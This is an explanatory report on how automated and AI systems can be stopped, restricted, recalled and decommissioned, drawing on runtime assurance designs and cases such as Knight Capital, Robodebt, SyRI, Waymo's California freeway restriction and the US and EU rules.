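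Engineers call the general form the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a primary controller that may not be fully verified, a backup controller that continuously computes a safe response, and decision logic that switches between them. The switch has to happen while the backup can still recover. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to ensure this, which is to work out what would happen if the primary controller acted for one more interval and the backup then took over.

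Suppose the waterworks replaces its simple controller with a learned one that saves electricity by pumping at cheap times. The tank overflows at height $H$. The level can rise by at most $r$ a minute, the monitor checks every $\Delta$ minutes, and the backup needs $c$ minutes to close the valve. The monitor must switch to the backup at or below

$$H - r(\Delta + c).$$

If the tank overflows at 3.5 metres, the level rises 5 centimetres a minute, the monitor checks it every minute and the valve takes four minutes to close, the monitor has to switch at 3.25 metres. Below that level, nothing the learned controller does can cause an overflow, so nobody has to understand how it works. Keeping the tank from running dry needs a second limit. The guarantee depends on how fast the valve closes. If corrosion slows it to ten minutes, the monitor would have to switch at 2.95 metres, which is below the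 normal maximum of three.

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the system is safe only if the backup and the decision logic run correctly. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that runs both on a separate processor and uses the architecture to protect against malware in the complex controller. A second copy of the same program would have the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes such faults as common in components that learn from data.

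The backup controller can itself be difficult to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks at runtime can replace advance verification of the backup. In one case study, neural network controllers steered simulated groups of F-16s without collisions, although they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

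An administrative system can use the same idea if someone can write down the safe limits, such as HMRC's cap of 50 new Child Benefit cases a week. Legal limits can change overnight, unlike physical limits such as the height of a tank, which stay the same for years. In Australia, a simple check that blocked every cancellation without a recorded answer to each legal question would have stopped the 964 unlawful ones, but only if somebody had added the new question when the law changed in 2022.

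### How much to stop, and what triggers it

A partial stop does less damage than a full one, so an operator can use it sooner and on weaker evidence. It is possible only if the designers built the parts to work separately. DEWR could pause individual penalties while job seekers' payments and obligations continued. But a stop that covers too little can let the harm continue elsewhere. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires the stop controls on linked machines to halt related equipment too, if leaving it running could be dangerous.

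An automatic trigger is faster than a person, but it also causes false alarms. Suppose a sensor checks a process once a minute, raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 checks and misses 1% of real faults. With independent sensors, the possible rules compare as follows:

| What triggers the stop | False stops | Real faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | About 5 a year | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | About 10 a year | 0.01% |
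| Both of two sensors | About one in 19,000 years | 2% |
| Any two of three sensors | About one in 6,000 years | 0.03% |

If a real fault occurs once every two years, more than 90% of the stops from a single sensor would be false, and staff would soon want to disconnect it. Requiring two of three sensors to agree solves most of this problem. The real figures would be worse than those in the table, since one power dip or one wrong calibration can affect all three sensors. People should also have a manual stop control, because they may see a danger that no sensor measures.

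The stop command should not pass through the system it is meant to stop. *Safety Alert Emergency stops*, from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, requires that no electrical or electronic fault can impair a stop control. For an office system, this could mean a separate account at the bank that can reject the agency's payment file, or a network switch that staff can reach when their normal login fails. A button on the supplier's website is not independent of the system if the supplier runs the software in its own data centre.

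### Who can stop it, and how it starts again

A sensible rule is to let many people stop a system and few restart it. The Machinery Regulation reflects this by requiring that, where a machine has several control positions, using one locks out the others, except for their stop controls. Staff who stop a system in good faith should face no penalty if the stop proves unnecessary, for the same reasons as with an override.

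Easy access also helps anyone who wants to cause disruption, because an attacker could use the stop mechanism to halt a payment system without having to break it. Remote-controlled machines in the EU must respond only to signals from the intended control units, and an office system needs similar protection, with a log of each use. The operator can match the protection to the harm a false stop would cause. For example, one duty officer might be allowed to halt suspensions alone, while halting payments might require two officers who can both be reached at night.

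A stop also interrupts some tasks partway through. If the agency has sent a payment to the bank but not yet recorded it, the system may pay the same person twice when it restarts. The designers can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the bank reject repeats. For every other kind of task, they have to decide whether the system should finish it, reverse it or hold it for a person when a stop interrupts it.

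Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, but only allow someone to restart it with a separate, deliberate action. The South Australian alert adds that where several people work on the same machine, nobody may restart it until every stop control that was used has been reset. Otherwise a worker at one end could start the machine while a colleague was still clearing a jam at the other. In an office, the legal and technical teams might each have their own stop control, so that a software fix alone could not restart a system that the lawyers had stopped.

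### A test schedule

A stop mechanism can break without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it on an ordinary day. If it fails silently at an average rate of $\lambda$ times a year and staff test and repair it every $T$ years, a failure lies undiscovered for half the interval on average. The share of time during which the stop would not work is therefore roughly

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

A stop mechanism that fails on average once in ten years is out of order about 5% of the time if staff test it yearly, and 0.4% if they test it monthly. Incomplete tests give much less protection. Suppose half the failures occur in the wiring, which staff test every month, and half in the valve, which they never test. Over ten years, the stop would be out of order about a fifth of the time, even though every monthly test of the wiring gave an accurate result.

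A reasonable starting schedule, to tighten where a failed stop could injure people, would be:

| Test | When | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated faults on a test copy | Before launch and after every software change | Whether the trigger reacts to the right conditions |
| Stop signal with the final action blocked | Monthly | Whether the command gets through |
| Full stop of the live system at a quiet time | Yearly, and after changes to connected equipment | Whether everything reaches the safe state, and how long it takes |
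| Loss of power and network | Yearly | Whether the stop works without either |
| Unannounced drill with the staff on duty | Twice a year | Whether people recognise the problem and dare to press the button |
| Restart | After every full stop | Whether work has been lost or duplicated |
| Search for disabled alarms and bypassed triggers | Quarterly | Whether staff have switched off protection that annoyed them |

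The timed full stop gives the value of $c$ in the tank formula, so it would reveal the corroded valve before the tank overflowed. If a system is too important to stop even briefly, staff can stop one region or one server at a time. An operator that is afraid to do even that has no usable stop mechanism.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated order router malfunctioned, and staff took 45 minutes to stop it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the causes in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

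The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. An old function called Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop sending orders. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

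In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them before trading began at 9:30.

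The eighth server then began trading without limit. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, roughly $10 million for each minute the router had run. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

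Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. They could not stop it quickly for several reasons:

- Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.
- The main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy.
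- The account where the trades collected also held positions from other sources, so staff could not tell where these ones came from.
- Technical staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

The most instructive mistake is the last one, in which Knight's staff tried to diagnose the problem before stopping the system. Their wrong diagnosis made the problem worse. If they had disconnected the router first, the wrong diagnosis would have cost the firm nothing.

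A check on the router's output would have helped, such as one the SEC mentions that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A watchdog timer would not have helped, because the router was running at full speed. The account also had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could block orders. If the positions built up evenly, they passed that limit within about a second. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because one of its trading groups already had them for some strategies.

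Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Because test data can stay in use after a test, a test schedule needs a final step in which somebody confirms that the test is over.

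### What trading rules now require

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, before the accident. The rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, are abnormal in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but a drafting error meant it confirmed only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

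The requirements the SEC lists do not mention a button that cancels all orders, but EU technical standards have required one since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue, and must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Trading venues must also be able to cancel a member's orders, so orders can be cancelled without relying on the firm's own computers.

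Knight needed to block new orders. Cancelling existing ones would have done little, because they became trades almost at once. The EU standards also require a trading system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff re-enables it. With this limit, the firm does not depend on anyone recognising the fault in time.

### AI in power stations and waterworks

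Power stations, waterworks and factories are beginning to add AI to control equipment that already has its own stops. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint advice for these sites, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

Its central recommendation is that every process using AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds in advance for when this happens, such as a minimum accuracy for the AI, and update their emergency plans with instructions for bypassing or replacing it. They should also list the other components that rely on the AI, since these will lose that input when it stops.

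How hard an AI is to stop depends largely on what it is allowed to do. CISA gives the example of a system that reads data from a generator and recommends maintenance. If it fails, engineers can go back to a fixed maintenance schedule. An AI that changes the control settings itself is much riskier, because a problem can grow before staff notice it. CISA advises limiting such control where no person is involved. It also advises against using large language models for any safety decisions. These models have improved a lot in the year since that advice, but better accuracy alone would not resolve CISA's concerns about response times and auditing the models' decisions.

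Operators can secure some of this through their contracts. CISA suggests specifying when AI features can be switched off, giving the operator control over the switch, and asking whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier. It recommends testing first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in production. The advice is voluntary and leaves the thresholds and test intervals to the operator. A waterworks could therefore formally follow all of it and still set a threshold so low that the AI never hands over control.

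### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, will require that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and that it then halts in a safe state. This is better than requiring only an off switch, but the Act does not define the safe state. The supplier and the operator will have to define it together, because the supplier designs the button and the operator knows which families or machines depend on the system.

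Technical standards were meant to supply the details. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Suppliers therefore have no official standard for the stop function, which becomes compulsory for the first group of systems in December 2027.

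Machinery makers have firmer guidance. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that the regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 and will be the main technical law for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. From that date, a robot with AI must meet the regulation's detailed rules on stopping and restarting, almost a year before the much vaguer duty applies to software that screens job applicants. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add requirements matching those of the AI Act.

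### Programs that nobody can stop

Some developers deliberately build systems without a stop mechanism. A smart contract, for example, is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. If its developers give up the ability to change it, the contract will carry out its instructions for as long as the blockchain operates.

Tornado Cash is the best-known case of an automated system that nobody can switch off. Users deposit cryptocurrency in its contracts and withdraw it to a different address, which hides where the money came from. In 2020 its developers gave up control of the main contracts. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying it had been used to launder billions of dollars, and several users sued. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law covered property,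 and the court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The sanctions had deterred people from using the contracts, but the contracts kept running throughout, because nobody could have carried out an order to stop them.

Defenders of unchangeable contracts argue that a stop key is dangerous because a thief or a government could use it to freeze everyone's money. This objection is serious for a key that stops everything, but weaker for one that blocks new deposits and leaves withdrawals open, because a person who misused it could inconvenience users without trapping their money. Developers could also stop new deposits without a key by writing an expiry date for them into the contract from the start.

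The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires a way to terminate or interrupt smart contracts, but only those that carry out agreements to share data, so it would not cover a service like Tornado Cash. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting the requirement as part of a wider package of digital reforms. The requirement still stood in late October 2026, because the package had not become law and the EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act changed only rules on AI, aviation and machinery.

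Published AI models raise a similar problem, because a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer switch off other people's copies. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. If the developer discovers a dangerous fault and asks 1,000 people to delete their copies, and 99% of them do, ten copies remain and each can be copied again. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) treats the ability to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a model as a high-priority step in managing risk. A developer can keep this ability for longer by releasing the model in stages or giving people access to it without handing over the weights, and the paper lists both measures.

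An organisation that runs a published model on its own servers, such as a benefits agency, can still switch it off whenever it likes. It is also better protected if a supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws the product. However, once the model is published, the developer can no longer recall it from people who intend to misuse it.

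## Who can order a system stopped, and what has led them to do it

Unless a stop mechanism triggers automatically, someone with authority has to decide to use it. The operator can usually act fastest but may hesitate because stopping the system is expensive or means admitting a mistake. Several outside bodies can then force the operator to stop it.

| Body | What lets it act | Usual speed | Who has to prove what | How it enforces a stop |
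|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own judgement | Minutes to years | In practice, often the critics, who have to persuade it | It controls the system |
| Court | A claim by somebody entitled to sue | Often years, though an interim order can take days | Usually the claimant, that the system is unlawful | Binding orders, with penalties for disobeying them |
| Sector regulator that issues permits | A breach of the permit, or a danger | Days in an emergency | The regulator, that there is a danger, and then the company, that it has fixed it | Restricts or withdraws the permit |
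| Data protection authority | Unlawful use of personal data | Days to years | The operator must be able to show that it complies | Bans the processing and fines the operator |
| Market surveillance authority, which checks that products on sale are safe and lawful | A product that is dangerous or breaks the rules | Weeks to months | The authority, using documents that the supplier has to keep | Orders a withdrawal or recall |
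| Legislature | A majority vote | Months to years | Nobody, in a legal sense | Changes the law or cuts off the money |

Some of these ranges are wide because a body may have both an emergency power and a slower ordinary procedure. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber six years after drivers complained. Italy's authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data in ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked access from Italy almost immediately and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check.

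Who bears the burden of proof can matter as much as who has the formal power to stop a system. If critics have to prove that a system is harmful or unlawful, it keeps running while they look for evidence, whereas it stays off if the operator has to prove it safe first. A legislature can avoid the question by banning a system that nobody has proved harmful, or it can authorise one that a court has just found unlawful.

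Ombudsmen and auditors can usually only make recommendations. The National Audit Office could criticise HMRC's Child Benefit checks but could not halt them. Reports from these bodies give courts, ministers and journalists evidence they would struggle to obtain themselves, but an operator can accept most of the recommendations and still leave the system running.

### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

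*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. The researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents, mostly in 2020. Thirty-three of the systems were in North America, 21 in Europe (including 10 in the UK) and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. More than half (32) were in policing and law, and 12 dealt with welfare and benefit fraud.

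Public bodies cancelled 31 of the systems after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that came before any known use. Excluding those 18, nearly three quarters of the cancellations came after the system had begun making or influencing real decisions.

The researchers also coded the factors behind each cancellation. One system could have several, and the average was 2.4.

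| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| The government doubted that the system did its job | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 | 21% |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
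| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

The most common factor was poor performance, which an operator can find by testing its own system. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and used their findings when deciding not to adopt the system. But an agency may find it easier to announce that a system performed poorly than to admit that it was unlawful, so the stated reason may not always be the main one.

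"Legal action" includes more than lawsuits. In nine of the 19 cases, city councils passed local laws against facial recognition or predictive policing. In at most ten, a court case or formal complaint was the only legal action, so the 31% figure overstates how often courts stopped a system.

Critical media coverage preceded 17 of the 31 cancellations of systems already in use, and 18 resulted from a government review or legal challenge. Reviewers who could not order a stop sometimes still had an effect. In 2020, Canada's privacy commissioner announced that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, would stop offering its service in the country in response to a joint investigation. Redden and colleagues found critical press coverage in almost every case with a critical government review, so the effect of the reviews alone is hard to judge.

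### Forty campaigns and how they went

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied campaigns against 40 systems, including some that survived. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using 16. The sample covers commercial products such as chatbots and hiring software as well as public services. From timelines of each campaign, the researchers identified six phases:

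1. *Discovery*: people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for over a year before a report made it public.
2. *Diagnosis*: critics collect evidence by testing the system or examining how its designers made their choices. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed system would affect 1,200 patients.
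3. *Dissemination*: critics take their evidence to the public, the press or politicians. Oregon decided to stop using a child welfare screening tool two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it.
4. *Dialogue*: the organisation answers its critics, not always politely. An official at a US eating disorder charity accused a woman of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, then retracted the accusation.
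5. *Decision*: the organisation repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or another body forces it to stop. The health software company Epic chose to rebuild a model for predicting sepsis that several hundred US hospitals had used.
6. *Death*: the organisation moves to another way of working, and people whom the system harmed may seek redress.

Campaigns can skip or repeat phases, and the researchers do not offer the phases as instructions. But the phases help explain why a campaign can stall. Jordan's government, for example, refused to publish the poverty indicators that its system uses to allocate cash assistance, so critics who knew about the system had trouble with the diagnosis phase. Jordan was still using the system when the study appeared.

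Johnson and colleagues also identified seven factors that affected whether and how quickly organisations gave a system up:

| Factor | What made abandonment easier or faster |
|---|---|
| Users or subjects | The people affected used the system themselves and knew it was there |
| Value proposition | The organisation had stated its reason for having the system, so critics could dispute it |
| Dependencies | Few other systems and procedures relied on it |
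| Public notice | The organisation announced its plans before using the system |
| Access | Outsiders could test it |
| Visibility | Criticism reached the press or spread widely online |
| Regulation | Lawmakers were willing to ban that kind of system |

A chatbot does well on most of these factors, because its users can test it, publish the results and manage without it. A benefits system may do badly on all seven. Claimants may not know that software assessed them, outsiders cannot run it, and the agency needs another way to make decisions if the system is stopped. When courts ruled against systems that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials had to improvise a new process and train human assessors.

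Most of the organisations that abandoned a system did so by choice. Courts and existing regulators took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement. Johnson and colleagues found that new laws banning a type of system took far less time and money.

This comparison probably makes the bans look faster than they were. Redden and colleagues point out that years of campaigning preceded the local bans in their sample, and counting from when a bill reaches the council leaves out those years. Many of the bans also covered technology that the city was not yet known to use, so nobody had to replace anything. A ban on the software that pays a city's pensions would take much longer to carry out, even if the council passed it quickly.

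### What these samples leave out

Neither study can show how often systems get cancelled or what usually causes it. An agency that quietly lets a contract lapse because the software was poor leaves little for researchers to find. Systems that nobody challenges are also missing from both studies.

Suppose public bodies have removed 200 systems, 50 after press coverage and 150 quietly. If researchers find 80% of the publicised removals and 10% of the quiet ones, their sample will contain 40 publicised removals and 15 quiet ones. Press coverage will have preceded 73% of the removals in the sample, although it preceded only 25% of all removals.

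To learn whether press coverage makes cancellation more likely, researchers would also need to know how many systems received such coverage and survived. Johnson and colleagues provide some of this evidence with 16 systems that survived. But they chose cases partly for how well documented they were and how many subjects they covered, so the 24 abandoned systems out of 40 don't give a success rate for campaigns. They also counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it, so the predictive policing product PredPol counts as abandoned although dozens of US cities had contracts for it.

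Of Redden and colleagues' 61 cases, 18 are advance bans. These show what persuades politicians to refuse a technology, which is a different decision from stopping a system that an operator already depends on. The 31 systems cancelled after implementation are the best evidence about the second decision, though they are still a selective sample.

### SyRI and a court that could not check the system

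The Dutch government created System Risk Indication (SyRI) in 2014 to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. SyRI combined records from several public bodies, such as those on income, benefits and housing, and flagged people for investigation. The government used it in only a few districts and kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection if they knew how it worked.

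Civil rights groups sued, joined by a trade union and two writers. About two years later, on 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque for anybody, including the court, to check whether the intrusion was justified. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

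The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anybody. Johnson and colleagues say SyRI falsely predicted fraud by thousands of low-income residents, but that better describes the separate Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. Secrecy often protects an operator by keeping evidence from its critics, but here it counted against the government, because a state that interferes with private life has to justify doing so. SyRI was also fairly easy to end in practice, since no family's payments relied on it.

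### Robodebt and the years it survived

Australia's Robodebt scheme recovered supposed overpayments of benefits. From 2016, its software spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings they had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The agency then demanded money back unless the person could disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

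The scheme ran for more than three years despite extensive scrutiny. In 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, Terry Carney, decided several appeals on the ground that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The agency neither appealed these decisions nor changed its method. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the scheme in April 2017 and recommended improvements, and a Senate committee called for its suspension that June.

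In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton became the first person to challenge the method in the Federal Court. The agency recalculated her debt as zero, which removed the reason for a ruling. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued with her own case. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone, and days later it conceded her case.

Many people had therefore found the fault long before the scheme ended, but none of them could make the agency stop. The Tribunal could set aside only the debt under review, the Ombudsman and the Senate committee could only recommend, and the agency could avoid a court judgment by giving in to one claimant at a time. If the agency had been required to suspend the method after the first few reversals on the same legal ground, unless it appealed and won, the scheme would probably have ended in 2017. Redden and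 colleagues describe a similar pattern in Michigan, where an automated system for detecting unemployment fraud also left people to prove their innocence and ran for years despite reviews and lawsuits.

### A partial stop for Waymo

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways by adding a condition to the company's permit. On 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless taxis had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesperson called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of repeated incursions into places where people were working.

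Under regulations the state approved on 28 April 2026, the California DMV can restrict an autonomous vehicle permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. It can limit the number of cars, where and when they run, or the types of road they use, or it can require a person in the vehicle. The company may request a hearing within five days, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction applies in the meantime. On most other grounds, the department must give 30 days' notice.

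The restriction ends when the company convinces the department that it has fixed the fault. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Its cars could still drive on city streets. The order covered only California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

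The whole process took longer than six days. Waymo cars drove into construction zones on 18 May, and the company recalled its software and paused freeway rides, then brought the service back later in the year. The DMV tried milder restrictions before imposing the November one, almost six months after the May incidents.

Waymo replied that the incident on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, and it cites an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes compared with human drivers. That figure is a serious argument against taking all its cars off the road, because some passengers would travel with more dangerous human drivers instead. It is a weaker argument against restricting freeway driving, because an average across all the company's driving can hide a fault that appears only near roadworks, and the people most at risk from that fault are construction workers, who did not choose to ride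 in the car. The partial stop addressed the fault and kept most of the service, and presumably most of its safety benefit.

Under the regulations, the head of the department or an employee the head appoints conducts the hearing, so a company that thinks the order is wrong first has to persuade the body that issued it. A court or independent tribunal would be a better judge, provided the restriction stayed in force until the ruling.

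Since July 2026, the rules have also required manufacturers of lighter driverless vehicles to certify that, within two minutes of a message from an emergency official, they will direct their cars to leave or avoid an area. A fire chief can therefore have these cars cleared from a street without waiting for the regulator to decide whether they are safe in general.

### An American rule that made stopping the default

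US federal agencies do not need a comparable permit to run software, but a rule from April 2025 resembles one. Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), required agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI systems that lacked safeguards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

Agencies had 365 days to introduce seven minimum practices. They had to test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. If a use did not meet these requirements, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

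The deadline passed on 3 April 2026 with mixed results. The government technology news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

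The Department of Energy instead reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may have been correct, since a tool that helps staff draft documents does not necessarily determine anyone's rights. But an agency that wants to keep a system also decides whether the requirements apply to it.

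The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventory. In January, FedScoop had found that Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify without a complete impact assessment. Immigration agents use the app to photograph people and check their identity against a database. FedScoop reported that the department published its updated inventory in July, more than three months late. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether its use of the app met the rule's requirements.

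The number of systems that agencies retired is a poor measure of success, because adding the safeguards was better than retiring a system wherever that was possible. Outsiders need evidence that the safeguards work, and most of it comes from the agencies themselves. Even the independent reviewer of an impact assessment works for the agency, though not on the team that developed the system. The section that contains the duty to discontinue a system sets no penalty for ignoring that duty.

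An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Agencies have rarely used waivers so far, but this ground becomes easier to satisfy as an agency grows more dependent on a system. An agency that had neglected its fallback could cite the disruption a shutdown would cause as a reason to keep the system running. OMB could prevent this by allowing such a waiver only once and requiring the agency to have a tested fallback before it expires.

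### Withdrawal and recall under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority evaluates an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system in its own country. The European Commission and other member states then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act bans outright.

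Withdrawing a system prevents further supply, but an agency that already has it could keep using it. To stop a system already in use, an authority needs to order a recall, which means having the system returned to the supplier, taken out of service or disabled. The authority should first find out what will do the system's work afterwards.

Under Article 82, the authority can also act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, for instance by requiring the supplier to remove the risk. Article 26 will require operators to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates such a risk. The Commission can require suppliers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall them.

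Authorities can already act against prohibited practices, but they cannot order a recall for breach of the high-risk duties until those duties begin to apply in December 2027. Many older systems will remain exempt after that.

Simple software may not be covered by these AI rules at all. M-25-21 expressly excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, and the AI Act's recitals do so in similar terms. Robodebt divided yearly income by 26, and Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework cancelled payments by fixed rules, so probably neither would have counted as AI under either measure. People harmed by such a system would have to rely on the operator, the courts, data protection law or the legislature to stop it.

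## Retiring a system and repairing what it leaves behind

When an operator gives up a system, or a court or regulator orders it to stop, the software usually stops long before its effects do. Wrong debts stay in people's records, staff keep using the old forms, and other organisations keep copies of the results. Decommissioning has to deal with all of this as well as with the computers. The operator should, in order:

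1. Map everything that depends on the system.
2. Choose between a sudden cut, a phased withdrawal and a period of running old and new side by side.
3. Preserve the evidence.
4. Remove the system's access and scheduled jobs.
5. Correct the records it wrote.
6. Compensate the people it harmed.
7. Make a named person responsible for whatever remains.
8. Check months later that neither staff nor a successor system still applies the old rules.

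Many operators skip the later steps. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an organisation abandoned a system after using it, the organisation did not reconsider the system's past decisions. Most of these organisations also paid no compensation. As far as the researchers knew, no employer rescreened the CVs its software had rejected.

### Finding out what depends on it

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency introduced a technical standard for government AI in July 2025 (DTA, 2025). Its *Statement 40* requires agencies to analyse the effects of retiring a system, including what depends on it and what could keep the service going. They also have to tell staff, partners and users when and why the system will close. The standard uses the word "must" for these steps, but the DTA's announcement only encouraged agencies to start applying it.

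Access logs show many dependencies, but a short log will miss most rare ones. A 30-day log has about a one in twelve chance of including a job that runs once a year, such as sending tax statements. The operator should examine at least a full year of logs. It can then announce a rehearsal and block one output for a few hours, so that anyone who still relies on it notices while staff can easily restore it. It should not block people's payments this way.

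### Three ways to switch it off

| Method | For | Against | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden cut | Ends the harm at once and leaves no room for postponement | Every overlooked dependency fails on the same day, and the fallback has to take all the work immediately | A harmful action that nobody needs, such as an unlawful penalty |
| Phased withdrawal | Problems appear while they affect few people | Harm continues for people in the later phases, and the withdrawal can stall halfway | A useful system with a working replacement |
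| Old and new side by side | Staff can compare results on the same cases and go back if necessary | The operator pays for both systems and has to investigate every disagreement | Payments, where one mistake could affect thousands of people |

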